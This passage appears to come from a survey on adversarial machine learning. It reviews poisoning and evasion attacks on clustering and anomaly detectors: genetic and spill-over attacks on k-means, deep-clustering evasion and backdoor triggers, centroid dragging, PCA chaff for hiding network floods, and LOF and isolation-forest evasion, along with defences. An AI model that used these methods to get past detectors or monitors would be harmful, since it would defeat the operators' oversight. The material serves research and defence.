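where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The old grouping then can't be a k-means solution any more.

The theorem does not guarantee that a dataset contains such a y. If the centres are at 0 and 10, the boundary is at 5. Removing a point at 4 from a cluster of 11 moves the first centre to −0.4 and the boundary to 4.8, so only points between 4.8 and 5 spill over. In a cluster of 101 points, the boundary would move only to 4.98. Changing one point therefore has little effect on large clusters with a clear gap between them. A point can also spill over without meeting the theorem's condition, as the second 5.5 in the earlier example does, but only because the other split has a lower k-means objective.

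A second theorem covers an attacker who knows the defender's distance measure only to within an error ζ. For y to spill over, its distance to the second centre minus its distance to the first must be negative. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the proof shows only that this difference is greater than some negative number, which allows a spill-over but doesn't establish that one will occur.

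*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) studies convex clustering theoretically. This method gives every point its own centre and penalises differences between centres. Points whose centres coincide form a cluster. Because the problem has a single solution, it is easier to analyse how far small changes in the data can shift the result.

Chhabra and colleagues attacked Ward's method on two collections of handwritten digits. In the UCI collection, whose images have only 64 pixels, changing one 4 moved 24 of 363 images from the cluster of 4s to the cluster of 1s, and changing one 9 moved 21 of 354 images from the 9s to the 8s. On MNIST the counts were 11 (4s to 1s) and 2 (3s to 2s), each out of 400. They also attacked k-means on measurements of wheat grains and hand postures, and 2 of 140 grains and 5 of 400 postures switched clusters. The k-means counts include the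 changed point, so only one other grain and four other postures switched. The digit counts appear to include it too, since the altered image is among the pictures of those that switched.

### A genetic attack on many points

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, published an attack that can change many points at once and is not limited to two well-separated clusters. The journal version appeared in 2022. This is the slower genetic attack that *Sonic* later sped up. If X is the data table and ε is a table of changes of the same size, it looks for the ε that minimises

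AMI(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ · ‖ε‖₀ · ‖ε‖∞

The first term is the same as in *Sonic*. The penalty multiplies the number of changed entries, ‖ε‖₀, by the size of the largest change, ‖ε‖∞. The attacker may alter only a chosen set of points and may not change any entry by more than δ. In the main experiments, that set contained the points in one cluster that were closest to the centre of another.

Cinà and colleagues set λ to 1/(255nd) for a table with n rows and d columns. If the features run from 0 to 1, the penalty can't exceed 1/255, or about 0.004, so it mainly affects the choice between attacks that do almost equal damage. Replacing AMI in the objective with the adjusted Rand index or the pairwise distance made little difference.

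The search starts with one random candidate and adds one more each round. To make it, the search picks an earlier candidate at random, favouring those with a low objective, and swaps entries between that one and the newest. It then adds random noise of up to δ to about 5% of the entries it may change, and resets about 0.1% of them to zero. Every candidate stays in the pool. Each round needs one query (one run of the clustering algorithm), and the attack returns the best candidate after 110 rounds.

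That is very few rounds for a table with hundreds of thousands of entries. So few were enough because Cinà and colleagues restricted the direction of the changes. A feature can rise only if its average is higher in the target cluster, and fall only if its average is lower. The altered points therefore all move towards the target, and the search only has to find which features to change and by how much. They prove that the search will find the best possible attack if it runs forever, since mutation can turn any candidate into any other and the best one always survives. The proof gives no guarantee for 110 rounds, and when the direction is restricted, it covers only attacks that obey the restriction.

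The experiments covered Ward's method, normalised spectral clustering and k-means++, which starts k-means from well-spread centres. The first dataset was 800 ankle boots and 800 shirts from FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and the attack moved the boots towards the shirts. All three algorithms got steadily worse as the attack budget grew. K-means++ held up better than spectral clustering, which suggests that the extra coordinates did not make spectral clustering safer.

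The second test used 1,600 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, frogs and cars. Cinà and colleagues passed the photographs through ResNet50, a deep image-recognition network, and clustered the resulting features. This gave better initial clusters, but the attack still damaged them badly, and the gap between k-means++ and spectral clustering widened. Cinà and colleagues applied the attack directly to the features, then reconstructed pictures that would produce the altered features to show what the poisoned photographs might look like.

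The third test used posts about baseball and gun politics from 20 Newsgroups, with 80 features computed from word counts. The attack targeted two ensembles, each of which runs several clusterings and keeps the one with the best-separated groups. One ran k-means 20 times, and the other ran spectral clustering with three similarity measures. Ensembles are usually robust to random noise, but the attack significantly reduced the clustering quality of both.

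In all three tests, the attacker had the defender's exact data. Cinà and colleagues dropped that assumption in another test, which used two separate samples of 1,600 clothing images. They built the attack on the first sample, as a surrogate for the defender's data, and it still lowered clustering quality on the second.

### Fewer pixels, and valid ones

Cinà and colleagues also repeated the single-point experiments, changing the same point with the same limit on each feature. The table gives the number of misclustered points and changed features for each attack. The genetic results are averages over 20 runs.

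| Data and algorithm | Spill-over attack: misclustered | Features changed | Genetic attack: misclustered | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI digits 4 and 1, Ward | 24 | 14 of 64 | 24 | 7 |
| UCI digits 9 and 8, Ward | 21 | 54 of 64 | 21 | 7 |
| MNIST 4 and 1, Ward | 11 | 152 of 784 | 12 | 75 |
| MNIST 3 and 2, Ward | 2 | 413 of 784 | 12 | 30 |
| Wheat grains, k-means | 2 | 7 of 7 | 2 | 3 |
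| Hand postures, k-means | 5 | 9 of 9 | 5 | 1 |

The genetic attack matched or beat the earlier one in every case and changed fewer features, but its changes were sometimes larger overall. For the MNIST 4s and 1s, it moved the altered image an average Euclidean distance of 783, compared with 585 for the earlier attack.

On the UCI digits, the genetic attack moved exactly 24 and 21 images in every run, even when the limit was halved or removed. Ward's method never undoes a merge, so a likely explanation is that these images had already formed a group and the altered point only determined which cluster that group joined. K-means assigns points one by one, which may be why fewer points spilled over.

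Cinà and colleagues' more serious objection to the earlier attack was that some of its altered images had pixel values above the maximum, which is 255 for MNIST and 16 for the UCI digits. No image file could contain such values, and a simple range check would catch them even if the images had ordinary depth scores. When they cut the values back to the valid range, the number of misclustered images fell from 24 to 21 for the UCI 4s and 1s and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST pair, and stayed at 21 for the UCI 9s and 8s. The attack therefore did not depend on the invalid values, but two of the original counts were slightly too high.

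### From clusters to classifiers

Researchers already knew that an attack on one classifier often works on another. Cinà and colleagues tested whether an attack on a clustering algorithm would also fool classifiers. They built an attack on k-means++ using 2,000 test images of boots and shirts, then gave the altered images to five classifiers trained on 60,000 clean FashionMNIST images. This was an evasion attack on the classifiers, because their training data had not changed.

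Before the attack, a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight boundary, classified boots and shirts with 75% accuracy, and one with a curved boundary reached 80%. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, reached 74% with 10 trees and 77% with 100, and a neural network reached 87%. All five became less accurate on the altered images as the changes grew larger and more numerous. The support vector machine with the curved boundary was the second most accurate on clean images but seemed more sensitive to the attack than the neural network.

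The restriction on direction may explain much of this. Each changed pixel of a boot moves towards the average shirt, so the image becomes slightly more like a shirt for any method that uses pixel values. Cinà and colleagues do not compare their attack with random changes of the same size, a comparison that would show how much of the loss came from ordinary damage to the images.

### The normalised version of spectral clustering

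*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives another, theoretical reason to be careful with normalised spectral clustering, the version that Cinà and colleagues attacked and that textbooks favour. It considers an adversary who can only make links inside the true clusters more likely. The unnormalised version recovers the two clusters exactly if the graph is dense enough and its eigenvalues are far enough apart. On some graphs where it succeeds, the normalised version keeps misplacing a constant share of the points, even though the adversary's changes make each cluster more tightly connected. The theorem does not explain the results of Cinà and colleagues, because their attacker alters points and tries to do harm.

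### Attacking deep clustering

Operators usually finish training a deep clustering model before they use it, so evasion attacks are possible. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) present what they describe as the first black-box attack on such models. The attacker submits an image and receives the probability that it belongs to each cluster.

The attack trains a generator, a neural network G that takes an image x and produces a change G(x). A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. The generator's other aim is to make

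‖C(x) − C(x + G(x))‖

as large as possible, where C(x) is the model's list of cluster probabilities, with a penalty if the change exceeds a limit. This needs no true labels. If the model originally put an image in the right cluster, a large enough shift in the probabilities will usually move it to a wrong one.

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra tested six models on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in 10 classes. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, which altered every test image. Accuracy is the share of images in the right cluster under the best possible matching of clusters to true classes.

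| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.79 → 0.10 | 0.43 → 0.07 | 0.85 → 0.12 |
| MiCE | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
| NNM | 0.84 → 0.41 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.81 → 0.25 |
| SCAN | 0.82 → 0.48 | 0.51 → 0.14 | 0.79 → 0.22 |
| SPICE | 0.92 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.15 | 0.94 → 0.16 |
| RUC | 0.90 → 0.33 | 0.53 → 0.26 | 0.87 → 0.30 |

Most of the altered images collapsed into a few clusters. CC put nearly all of them in one, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.10, the same as random guessing. The table doesn't show how the models rank by robustness, because the limit on the changes varied widely. According to the paper's appendix, the limit on STL-10 was about 10 for CC and 104 for SPICE.

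Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra's attack used 2,150 to 11,360 queries, a number they call minimal. Each query was a batch of 256 images, though, so the attacker sent the model between about 550,000 and 2.9 million images. Once trained, the generator can alter new images without further queries. The paper's main text does not explain how the attacker trains the generator without access to the model's workings. A generator normally learns by passing errors back through the model it attacks, which requires that access.

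Attacks transferred between some models but not others. On CIFAR-10, images built to fool SCAN cut RUC's normalised mutual information (similar to AMI, but not corrected for chance) from 0.83 to 0.45. Images built for CC barely lowered SPICE's score, from 0.85 to 0.84, and images built for SPICE had no effect on CC. On STL-10, some reported scores rose after the attack (from 0.56 to 0.87 for MiCE on images built for SPICE), so those results are hard to interpret.

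### A commercial service

Transfer also made it possible to attack Face++, a commercial service that sorts photographs by person. Face++ returns only cluster numbers, not probabilities, so the generator could not learn from it directly. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra instead trained CC on a public set of face photographs and built their attack against this surrogate. They then sent Face++ ten altered photographs of each of 28 people. Over ten random selections of photographs, the service's normalised mutual information fell from about 0.97 to about 0.62.

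They altered all 280 photographs, though, and trained the surrogate on the set those photographs came from. The test does not show whether altering a few photographs in an otherwise genuine album would cause other people's pictures to be put in the wrong group.

### Defences that failed

One of the two defences they tried was RUC, the last row of the table, an add-on that retrains a clustering model (here SCAN) to resist altered images. It took larger changes to break than the other models, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 0.33. RUC's designers had tested it only against attacks made for ordinary classifiers. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra suggest retraining on the output of their own generator, but they did not test this.

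The other defence was SSD, a deep outlier detector that checked images before they reached the clustering model. In each of 100 trials, the researchers applied the attack to about half of 8,000 test images, chosen at random. SSD caught 12% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 19% on CIFAR-100. When the researchers plotted the images along their main directions of variation, the altered and clean ones overlapped almost entirely.

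### Backdoors and newer image features

Since 2022, researchers have also studied attacks on the training of deep clustering models. The backdoor attack that Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026 exploits contrastive learning, in which a network sees two randomly cropped or recoloured copies of each image and learns to give them similar features. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, that tends to survive in both copies and is easier to match than the content of the picture. The network therefore learns similar features for images with the same trigger, and the clustering part of the training then reinforces this similarity.

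With triggers in 10% of the training images, accuracy on STL-10 was 77% for clean images and 10% for images with a trigger. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the figures were 88% and 73%. The triggers had almost no effect on a model trained on clean data, so the poisoned training caused the drop. The method also worked on three other contrastive models, whose accuracy on ImageNet-10 fell from about 90% to between 29% and 71%.

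In the strongest version of this attack, each class has its own trigger, so the attacker has to know which class the images belong to. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on triggered images was 81%. They also tried to repair poisoned models by training them to imitate a clean one, which helped but did not remove the backdoor completely. A defender who had a clean model could use it instead of repairing the poisoned one.

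Many analysts now run k-means or another standard method on features from a large pretrained network instead of training a clustering model. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 clustering methods in *VLM4Cluster*, including k-means and spectral clustering, on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. They fitted each method to clean images, then tested it on new images in which an existing attack on such networks had changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Among methods that use only images, the best average accuracy over 15 datasets was about 65% on clean images and 47% on altered ones.

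Eight of the methods also compare the images with words. These generally scored higher than the others after the attack, but they lost about as large a share of their performance, so most of their advantage came from starting higher. Hu and colleagues used an attack not designed for clustering, and one designed for it might do more damage. None of these experiments included the robust versions of k-means, some of which have proven guarantees.

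For text, the closest evidence comes from attacks on search. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts a document's words step by step to move its embedding, the list of numbers a language model computes from the text, close to a chosen target. The average cosine similarity between embedding and target was 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, and a single document was close enough to appear in the search results for 92% of the targets. The adjusted text was not fluent, but fluent documents that repeated the query's wording worked equally well. An attacker could in principle aim such documents at the gap between two clusters, but no one appears to have published a test of this.

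## Can an outlier detector be trained to accept an attack?

Operators often retrain an outlier detector on recent data because normal behaviour changes. Web traffic at noon differs from traffic at midnight, and a detector trained only on last year's traffic would raise many false alarms. But nobody checks most of the new data by hand, so an attacker can use it to change the detector rather than disguise the attack. The attacker sends data that the detector accepts, a little further from normal each time, until the retrained detector accepts the attack as well.

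### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data it takes to train a very simple detector to accept an attack. The detector computes the mean c of its n training points and flags a new point x if ‖x − c‖ > r, so the points it accepts lie in a ball of radius r around c. Each accepted point joins the training data and moves c slightly.

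The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge and can send new points, but can't change or delete old ones. They consider perfect knowledge realistic because anyone who can monitor the protected server sees much the same traffic as the detector.

Any point the detector accepts has the form c + b, where b is no longer than r. If the new point is one of m in the average, the centre moves by b/m. Only the part of b that points towards A helps the attacker, and that part is largest when b has length r and points straight at A. The best attack point is therefore on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to A. After the centre moves, the attacker places the next point on the new edge.

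Suppose the detector keeps all its data. The i-th attack point is then one of n + i points and moves the centre by 1/(n + i) of a radius. After i attack points the total displacement, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under 1/x over the preceding unit interval. To move the centre by D radii, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.

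However, a detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly, so many systems keep only a fixed number of points, n. The simplest version stores just the centre and updates it as c′ = c + (x − c)/n, as if the new point had replaced one at the mean. Each attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, regardless of how many came before, so after i attack points it has moved D = i/n radii.

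Suppose the detector has 1,000 training points and the target is three radii from the centre. The ball has to move two radii to reach the target, which takes at least 6,389 attack points if the detector keeps all its data and 2,000 if it has a fixed window. Moving the ball five radii would take about 147,000 points in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

Removing a random old point instead of the mean gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point is worse for the defender under Kloft and Laskov's own update rule, although they treat it as essentially equivalent. The oldest points lie around the original centre, behind the moving ball, so removing them also pushes the centre forward. With this rule, about 1,160 attack points would move the centre two radii.

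### Removing the nearest point

A more promising rule removes the old point nearest to the new one. If the attacker keeps sending points to the same edge of the ball, each one usually replaces an earlier attack point, and the genuine points elsewhere stay.

Against this rule, the attacker has to choose which point to replace. Each old point has a cell, the region closer to it than to any other old point. In each cell, the attacker finds the place inside the ball that is furthest from the old point in the direction of A, and then uses the cell with the biggest gain. This gives the best single step but not necessarily the best sequence of steps.

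Kloft and Laskov simulated 500 such steps against 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution, with between 2 and 100 features. The centre moved at a steady rate. With few features, it moved about as far as the centre of a detector that keeps all its data, but with many features the rule was even less secure than replacing the mean.

The size of the cells depends on the number of features. If n cells of equal size fill a ball of radius r in d dimensions, each has a radius of roughly r·n^(−1/d). For 100 points, each cell's radius is a tenth of the ball's in two dimensions but about 95% of it in a hundred dimensions. In high dimensions, the attacker can therefore replace a point with one almost a full radius further forward.

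### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

So far, every new point has come from the attacker. On a real server, most come from ordinary users, and these pull the centre back. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that innocent points are centred on the original mean. With a fixed window that replaces the mean, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, and an innocent point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change is

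(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

which is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, no matter how long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. Moving it two radii would take two thirds of all traffic. This is a much stronger guarantee than the logarithmic one, which only makes the attack slow.

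The proof assumes that the detector accepts every innocent point, even one that falls outside the ball after the ball has moved. A real detector would reject such points, so they would no longer pull the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted points would then rise, and the ball would move faster and leave more innocent points outside.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts to reject more than a fraction α of innocent points, the operator restores a safe copy and switches off learning for a while. With this rule, and if innocent traffic is symmetric about its mean, the limit becomes

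(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If the attacker sends 5% of the traffic and false alarms are capped at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it.

A harder problem is that both limits assume the mean of innocent traffic stays the same. If it did, there would be little reason to retrain the detector. When ordinary traffic drifts towards the target on its own, the attacker needs less than the formula gives, and an operator who sees more false alarms cannot easily tell whether an attack or the drift is causing them.

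### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to web servers at a German research institute and on 20 types of attack from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They based the features on how often each three-byte sequence appeared in a request.

Most points in this feature space do not correspond to any valid request. Kloft and Laskov approximated the points they wanted by joining pieces of genuine requests in the right proportions. They suggest putting the result in the body of a type of request for which servers should ignore the body. These requests are long, however, which could attract attention.

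In the first test, the attacker controlled all new traffic, and the detector used the nearest-point rule with 250 training requests. The attacker needed to replace at most 35% of the training data to get each type of attack accepted. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula for replacing the mean predicts, probably because of the approximations.

The attacks were only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball, far closer than in the two-radius example. At such distances, keeping all the data hardly helps. With 1,000 training points, moving the centre by 0.179 radii takes 196 attack points instead of 179. The exponential growth protects only against targets very different from normal traffic.

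Limiting the attacker's share of traffic helps more. The formula predicts that these attacks need a minimum of between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic. Kloft and Laskov checked this by simulating the attack with the 15.2% minimum, which targets Microsoft's web server software. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. They argue that such a share would be extremely expensive on a busy site, though on a quiet one it might be only a few hundred requests a day.

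### Tilting the normal directions

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues in Berkeley studied a detector that monitors an internet provider's whole network. The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, and wants it to cross the network unnoticed. The provider measures the total traffic on each link and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to look for unusual patterns.

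PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. If traffic on two links usually rises and falls together, the measurements lie near a diagonal line, and that line is the first principal component. A flood on only one link produces a point far from the line. With many links, the detector keeps the first few components, which span the "normal" subspace. It splits each measurement y into a part y_n in that subspace and a remainder y_a, and raises an alarm if ‖y_a‖² is above a threshold.

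The attacker can tilt the line by adding irregular traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, to the path of the planned attack. Suppose the traffic on each of two links has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The principal component is then at 45° to both axes, and the remainder is 71% of the size of a flood on the second link. If unrelated chaff adds 3 to the variance on that link, the component moves to about 15° from the link's axis and the remainder shrinks to 27%, so the detector now treats large swings on the second link as normal.

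Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. The first knows nothing about the traffic and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The second sees the traffic y on the link where the attack will enter. Whenever y is above its average α, this attacker adds (y − α)^θ of chaff, where θ sets the strength. This makes busy periods busier. The third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues call this unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the attack.

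They used 2004 traffic from Abilene, a research network linking 12 US sites. They trained the detector on one week of data, then simulated a flood along each of the 144 paths in each five-minute period of the following week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% of the second attacker's floods and 38% of the third's. With about 30% extra traffic, the third attacker evaded detection more than 90% of the time, although that much chaff might attract attention.

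Nelson (2010) reports in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that, even without chaff, the detector was weak at detecting floods on the two paths between Chicago and Los Angeles. The normal subspace was already closely aligned with these paths, so little of a flood along them fell outside it.

### Poisoning a little more each week

Providers would typically retrain such a detector every week and leave out any periods it had flagged. The attacker can respond by starting with very little chaff and adding more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog attack. Each week's detector is trained on the chaff that the previous one missed, so it is more likely to miss the next, slightly larger amount.

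When chaff made the traffic on the affected links grow by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff when growth was slow. At 15% a week, it rejected more at first, but the rejection rate fell to about 5% after a month.

Rubinstein and colleagues say that the gradual attack needs far less chaff than a single week of poisoning, which has to raise traffic by about 18% to hide half the floods. The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because traffic that grows by 5% a week is about 16% above its original level by the third week. The main advantage of the gradual attack is probably that traffic never jumps suddenly.

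The two figures also come from different data. The real traffic changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without an attack, so Rubinstein and colleagues simulated steadier traffic for the Boiling Frog tests. They argue that if a detector fails under these easy conditions, it would probably fail under realistic ones too. But a provider whose traffic was as unstable as Abilene's might not have relied on this detector.

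### A detector that ignores extremes

ANTIDOTE, the replacement that Rubinstein and colleagues propose, still looks for the directions in which the data vary most, but it measures variation differently. PCA uses variance, which squares distances from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. Changing the 5 to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 44, but the MAD is still 1. The MAD's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far off, is 50%, the highest possible.

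No simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, which tries many angles and narrows the search around the best one. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with medians, and assumes that very large remainders are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

Nelson reports that ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA for any given amount of chaff. If the second attacker's chaff increased traffic by 10%, ANTIDOTE would miss about 14% of floods, compared with 28% for PCA. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE was only slightly worse than PCA. By 5% extra traffic it was already better overall, and at 20% PCA was close to guessing.

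ANTIDOTE also resisted the gradual attack. When traffic grew by 2% a week, PCA missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. When traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the share of floods ANTIDOTE missed rose at first and then fell, because it detected more and more of the chaff and excluded it from the next week's training.

But nobody had designed the chaff to fool ANTIDOTE. The third attacker, who knew the whole network, did best against PCA and worst against ANTIDOTE, because the attack exploits how PCA works. An attacker who optimised chaff against PCA-GRID could well do better. Nelson lists the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. The 50% breakdown point doesn't settle it, because that figure concerns arbitrarily large errors in the estimate, and an attacker needs only an error large enough to hide one flood.

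### Surrounding an anomaly with company

Other detectors measure how crowded the area around a point is. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) studies poisoning of three detectors, two of which work this way. The attacker in this thesis can't alter the suspicious point. For instance, someone who wants to make a large purchase with a stolen card gains nothing by making a small one, but they can create other records that make the large purchase look normal.

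The first detector is DBSCAN, whose noise points can be treated as outliers. The attacker adds a chain of dense spots that extends a cluster to the anomaly. If the anomaly is a distance d from the cluster, Bhargava shows that minPts × ⌈d/(2ε)⌉ added points are enough. An attacker who knows the data needs fewer, because a few genuine points usually lie in the gap.

Bhargava tested this on records of network attacks, credit card fraud, thyroid disease and unusual web activity, with minPts set to 30. On average, the attacker had to control about 6% of the training data to hide a chosen anomaly.

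The second detector is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. This makes it useful for data in which some clusters are much denser than others. The calculation has three steps for a chosen number of neighbours k:

reach(o, p) = max(distance from p to its k-th neighbour, distance from o to p)

density(o) = 1 / (average of reach(o, p) over the k nearest neighbours p of o)

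LOF(o) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(o)

A score near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher score marks an outlier. Taking the larger of the two distances in the first step stops the density from becoming extremely high when two points almost coincide.

Suppose a dataset contains the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 on a line, and k = 2. The point 8 has neighbours at 3 and 2 and a score of 3.67, while the other four points all score 1. An attacker can lower the score of 8 without moving any of the original points. Adding a point at 7 reduces it to 2, and adding another at 9 reduces it to 1.33, so a detector with a threshold of 1.5 would accept 8.

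Bhargava shows that an attacker can often make LOF accept an anomaly by surrounding it with fewer than k new points. In the tests, with k set to 20, the attacker needed an average of 7.6 points, or 1.4% of the training data. The LOF attack needed less data than the DBSCAN attack partly because the attacker had to fill only the area around the anomaly, not the whole gap between it and the cluster. The two detectors also had different settings, so the figures do not show that LOF is always easier to poison.

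These attacks would also get around Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, because they barely raise the false alarm rate. With DBSCAN, the rate fell or stayed the same in all nine tests. With LOF, it rose in only one test, from 2% to 2.1%. The centroid detector's ball has a fixed size, so when it moves it no longer covers some innocent points. A density-based detector can accept a new region while still accepting the old ones, and the added points may even make some wrongly flagged points look normal.

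Bhargava proposes a different check for each detector. For DBSCAN, the defender shifts every point by a small random amount. A hidden anomaly sits at the end of a narrow chain, so it is more likely than a normal point to fall outside the cluster after the shift. But on one set of network traffic, this raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 5%. For LOF, the defender swaps a few of a point's neighbours for others slightly further away and looks for large changes in the score. This exposed between 20% and 100% of the hidden anomalies, depending on the data. The average over the nine tests was 72%, although the thesis reports 80%.

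### One-class support vector machines and deep detectors

Bhargava's third target was the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training data. A function φ first maps each point into a space with more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original data. The method then looks for the boundary that separates most of the points from the origin by as much as possible:

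minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(pn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The detector accepts a new point x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ. The variable ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls short of the boundary. The operator chooses p, which is usually written ν and is separate from the attacker's share of traffic. Unless ρ is zero, at most a fraction p of the training points fall outside the boundary.

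That limit is meant to control false alarms, but it also helps an attacker. Suppose p is 5% and there are 950 genuine points. If the attacker adds 51 copies of the anomaly, the copies make up slightly more than 5% of the data, so they cannot all be outside the boundary. Since they are identical, the detector has to accept them all, and the anomaly too. Removing duplicates would stop this crude version of the attack. Bhargava's attack instead adds points that gradually move the boundary until the anomaly is on the normal side, and the thesis tests it with flat and curved boundaries.

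Deep detectors can also learn from poisoned data. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues studied neural networks that monitor industrial equipment for attacks. They point out that it is hard to do serious physical damage while keeping the input data normal enough to evade such a detector. An attacker who wants to do the most damage may therefore prefer to poison the training data first, either to make the detector useless or to train it to miss a later attack.

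## Can an anomalous input be disguised from a trained detector?

An attacker who can't change the training data can try evasion, altering an anomalous input until its score drops below the detector's threshold. The altered input must still work as an attack.

### Moving towards normal data

Some detectors score an input by its distance from the average of past data. The smallest change that disguises an anomalous input is a straight move towards that average. If the detector accepts everything within a fixed radius of the average, an input three radii away has to move two radii. If the score is instead the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, the attacker only has to move the input close to ten normal points, which may be much nearer than the average.

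Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours, also falls as the input approaches a group. In the earlier example, with normal values at 0, 1, 2 and 3, an input at 8 scored 3.67. Moving the input to 5 lowers the score to 1.67, and moving it to 4.5 lowers the score to the example's threshold of 1.5, so the attacker can stop well short of the normal values.

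No published test seems to attack local outlier factor this way and give detection rates before and after the attack. Such tests also seem scarce for nearest-neighbour distances and one-class support vector machines. Most of the direct evidence on classical detectors concerns the isolation forest.

### How an isolation forest scores a point

Liu and colleagues introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It needs no labels and little computing power, which is why *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026) uses it in an intrusion detector for small devices.

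The forest consists of many random trees. To build each tree, the algorithm picks a random feature and a random value within that feature's range, then splits the data at that value. It splits each part the same way until every point is alone. A point's path length is the number of splits it goes through, and unusual points tend to have short paths. In an illustration from the original paper, reproduced in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a normal point takes twelve splits and an anomaly takes four.

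*Nowhere to Hide* (2022), which uses an isolation forest to catch adversarial examples, gives the score as

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

E[h(x)] is the average path length of x over all the trees, and n is the number of points in each tree. H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which software usually approximates as ln k + 0.577. Dividing by c(n) makes scores comparable between trees of different sizes. A score near 1 marks an outlier.

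Suppose the forest was trained on the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, and has enough trees for random variation to average out. The gap between 3 and 8 is five eighths of the range, so five eighths of the trees split there first, which isolates an input at 8 immediately. Its average path length across all trees is 1.43. For five points, c(n) is 2.57, so the score is 0.68.

Now the attacker lowers the input to 5. A first split at 6 no longer separates it from the normal values, so it continues down the tree with them and its path gets longer.

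| Input | Average path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 0.54 |
| 3.5 | 2.69 | 0.48 |
| 1 (a normal value) | 3.21 | 0.42 |

If the threshold is 0.6, lowering the input to about 6.3 is enough. Real data have many features, but when an input is unusual in only two of them, most of its short paths come from splits on those two, so the attacker can change those and leave the rest alone.

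### Attacking a score that has no gradient

Some designers treat the isolation forest as a safe first line of defence. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) put one in front of six classifiers that detect network attacks, and write that this screening step "cannot be targeted by FGSM or any other gradient-based method". FGSM is the one-step gradient attack by Goodfellow and colleagues.

An isolation forest's score doesn't change between neighbouring splits, so the gradient there is zero, and at a split the score jumps. K-means has the same property, but attackers got around it by trying many changes and keeping the ones that worked. The same approach suits an isolation forest because, with many trees, the jumps are small and the score falls steadily as the input moves towards the normal values, as the table shows.

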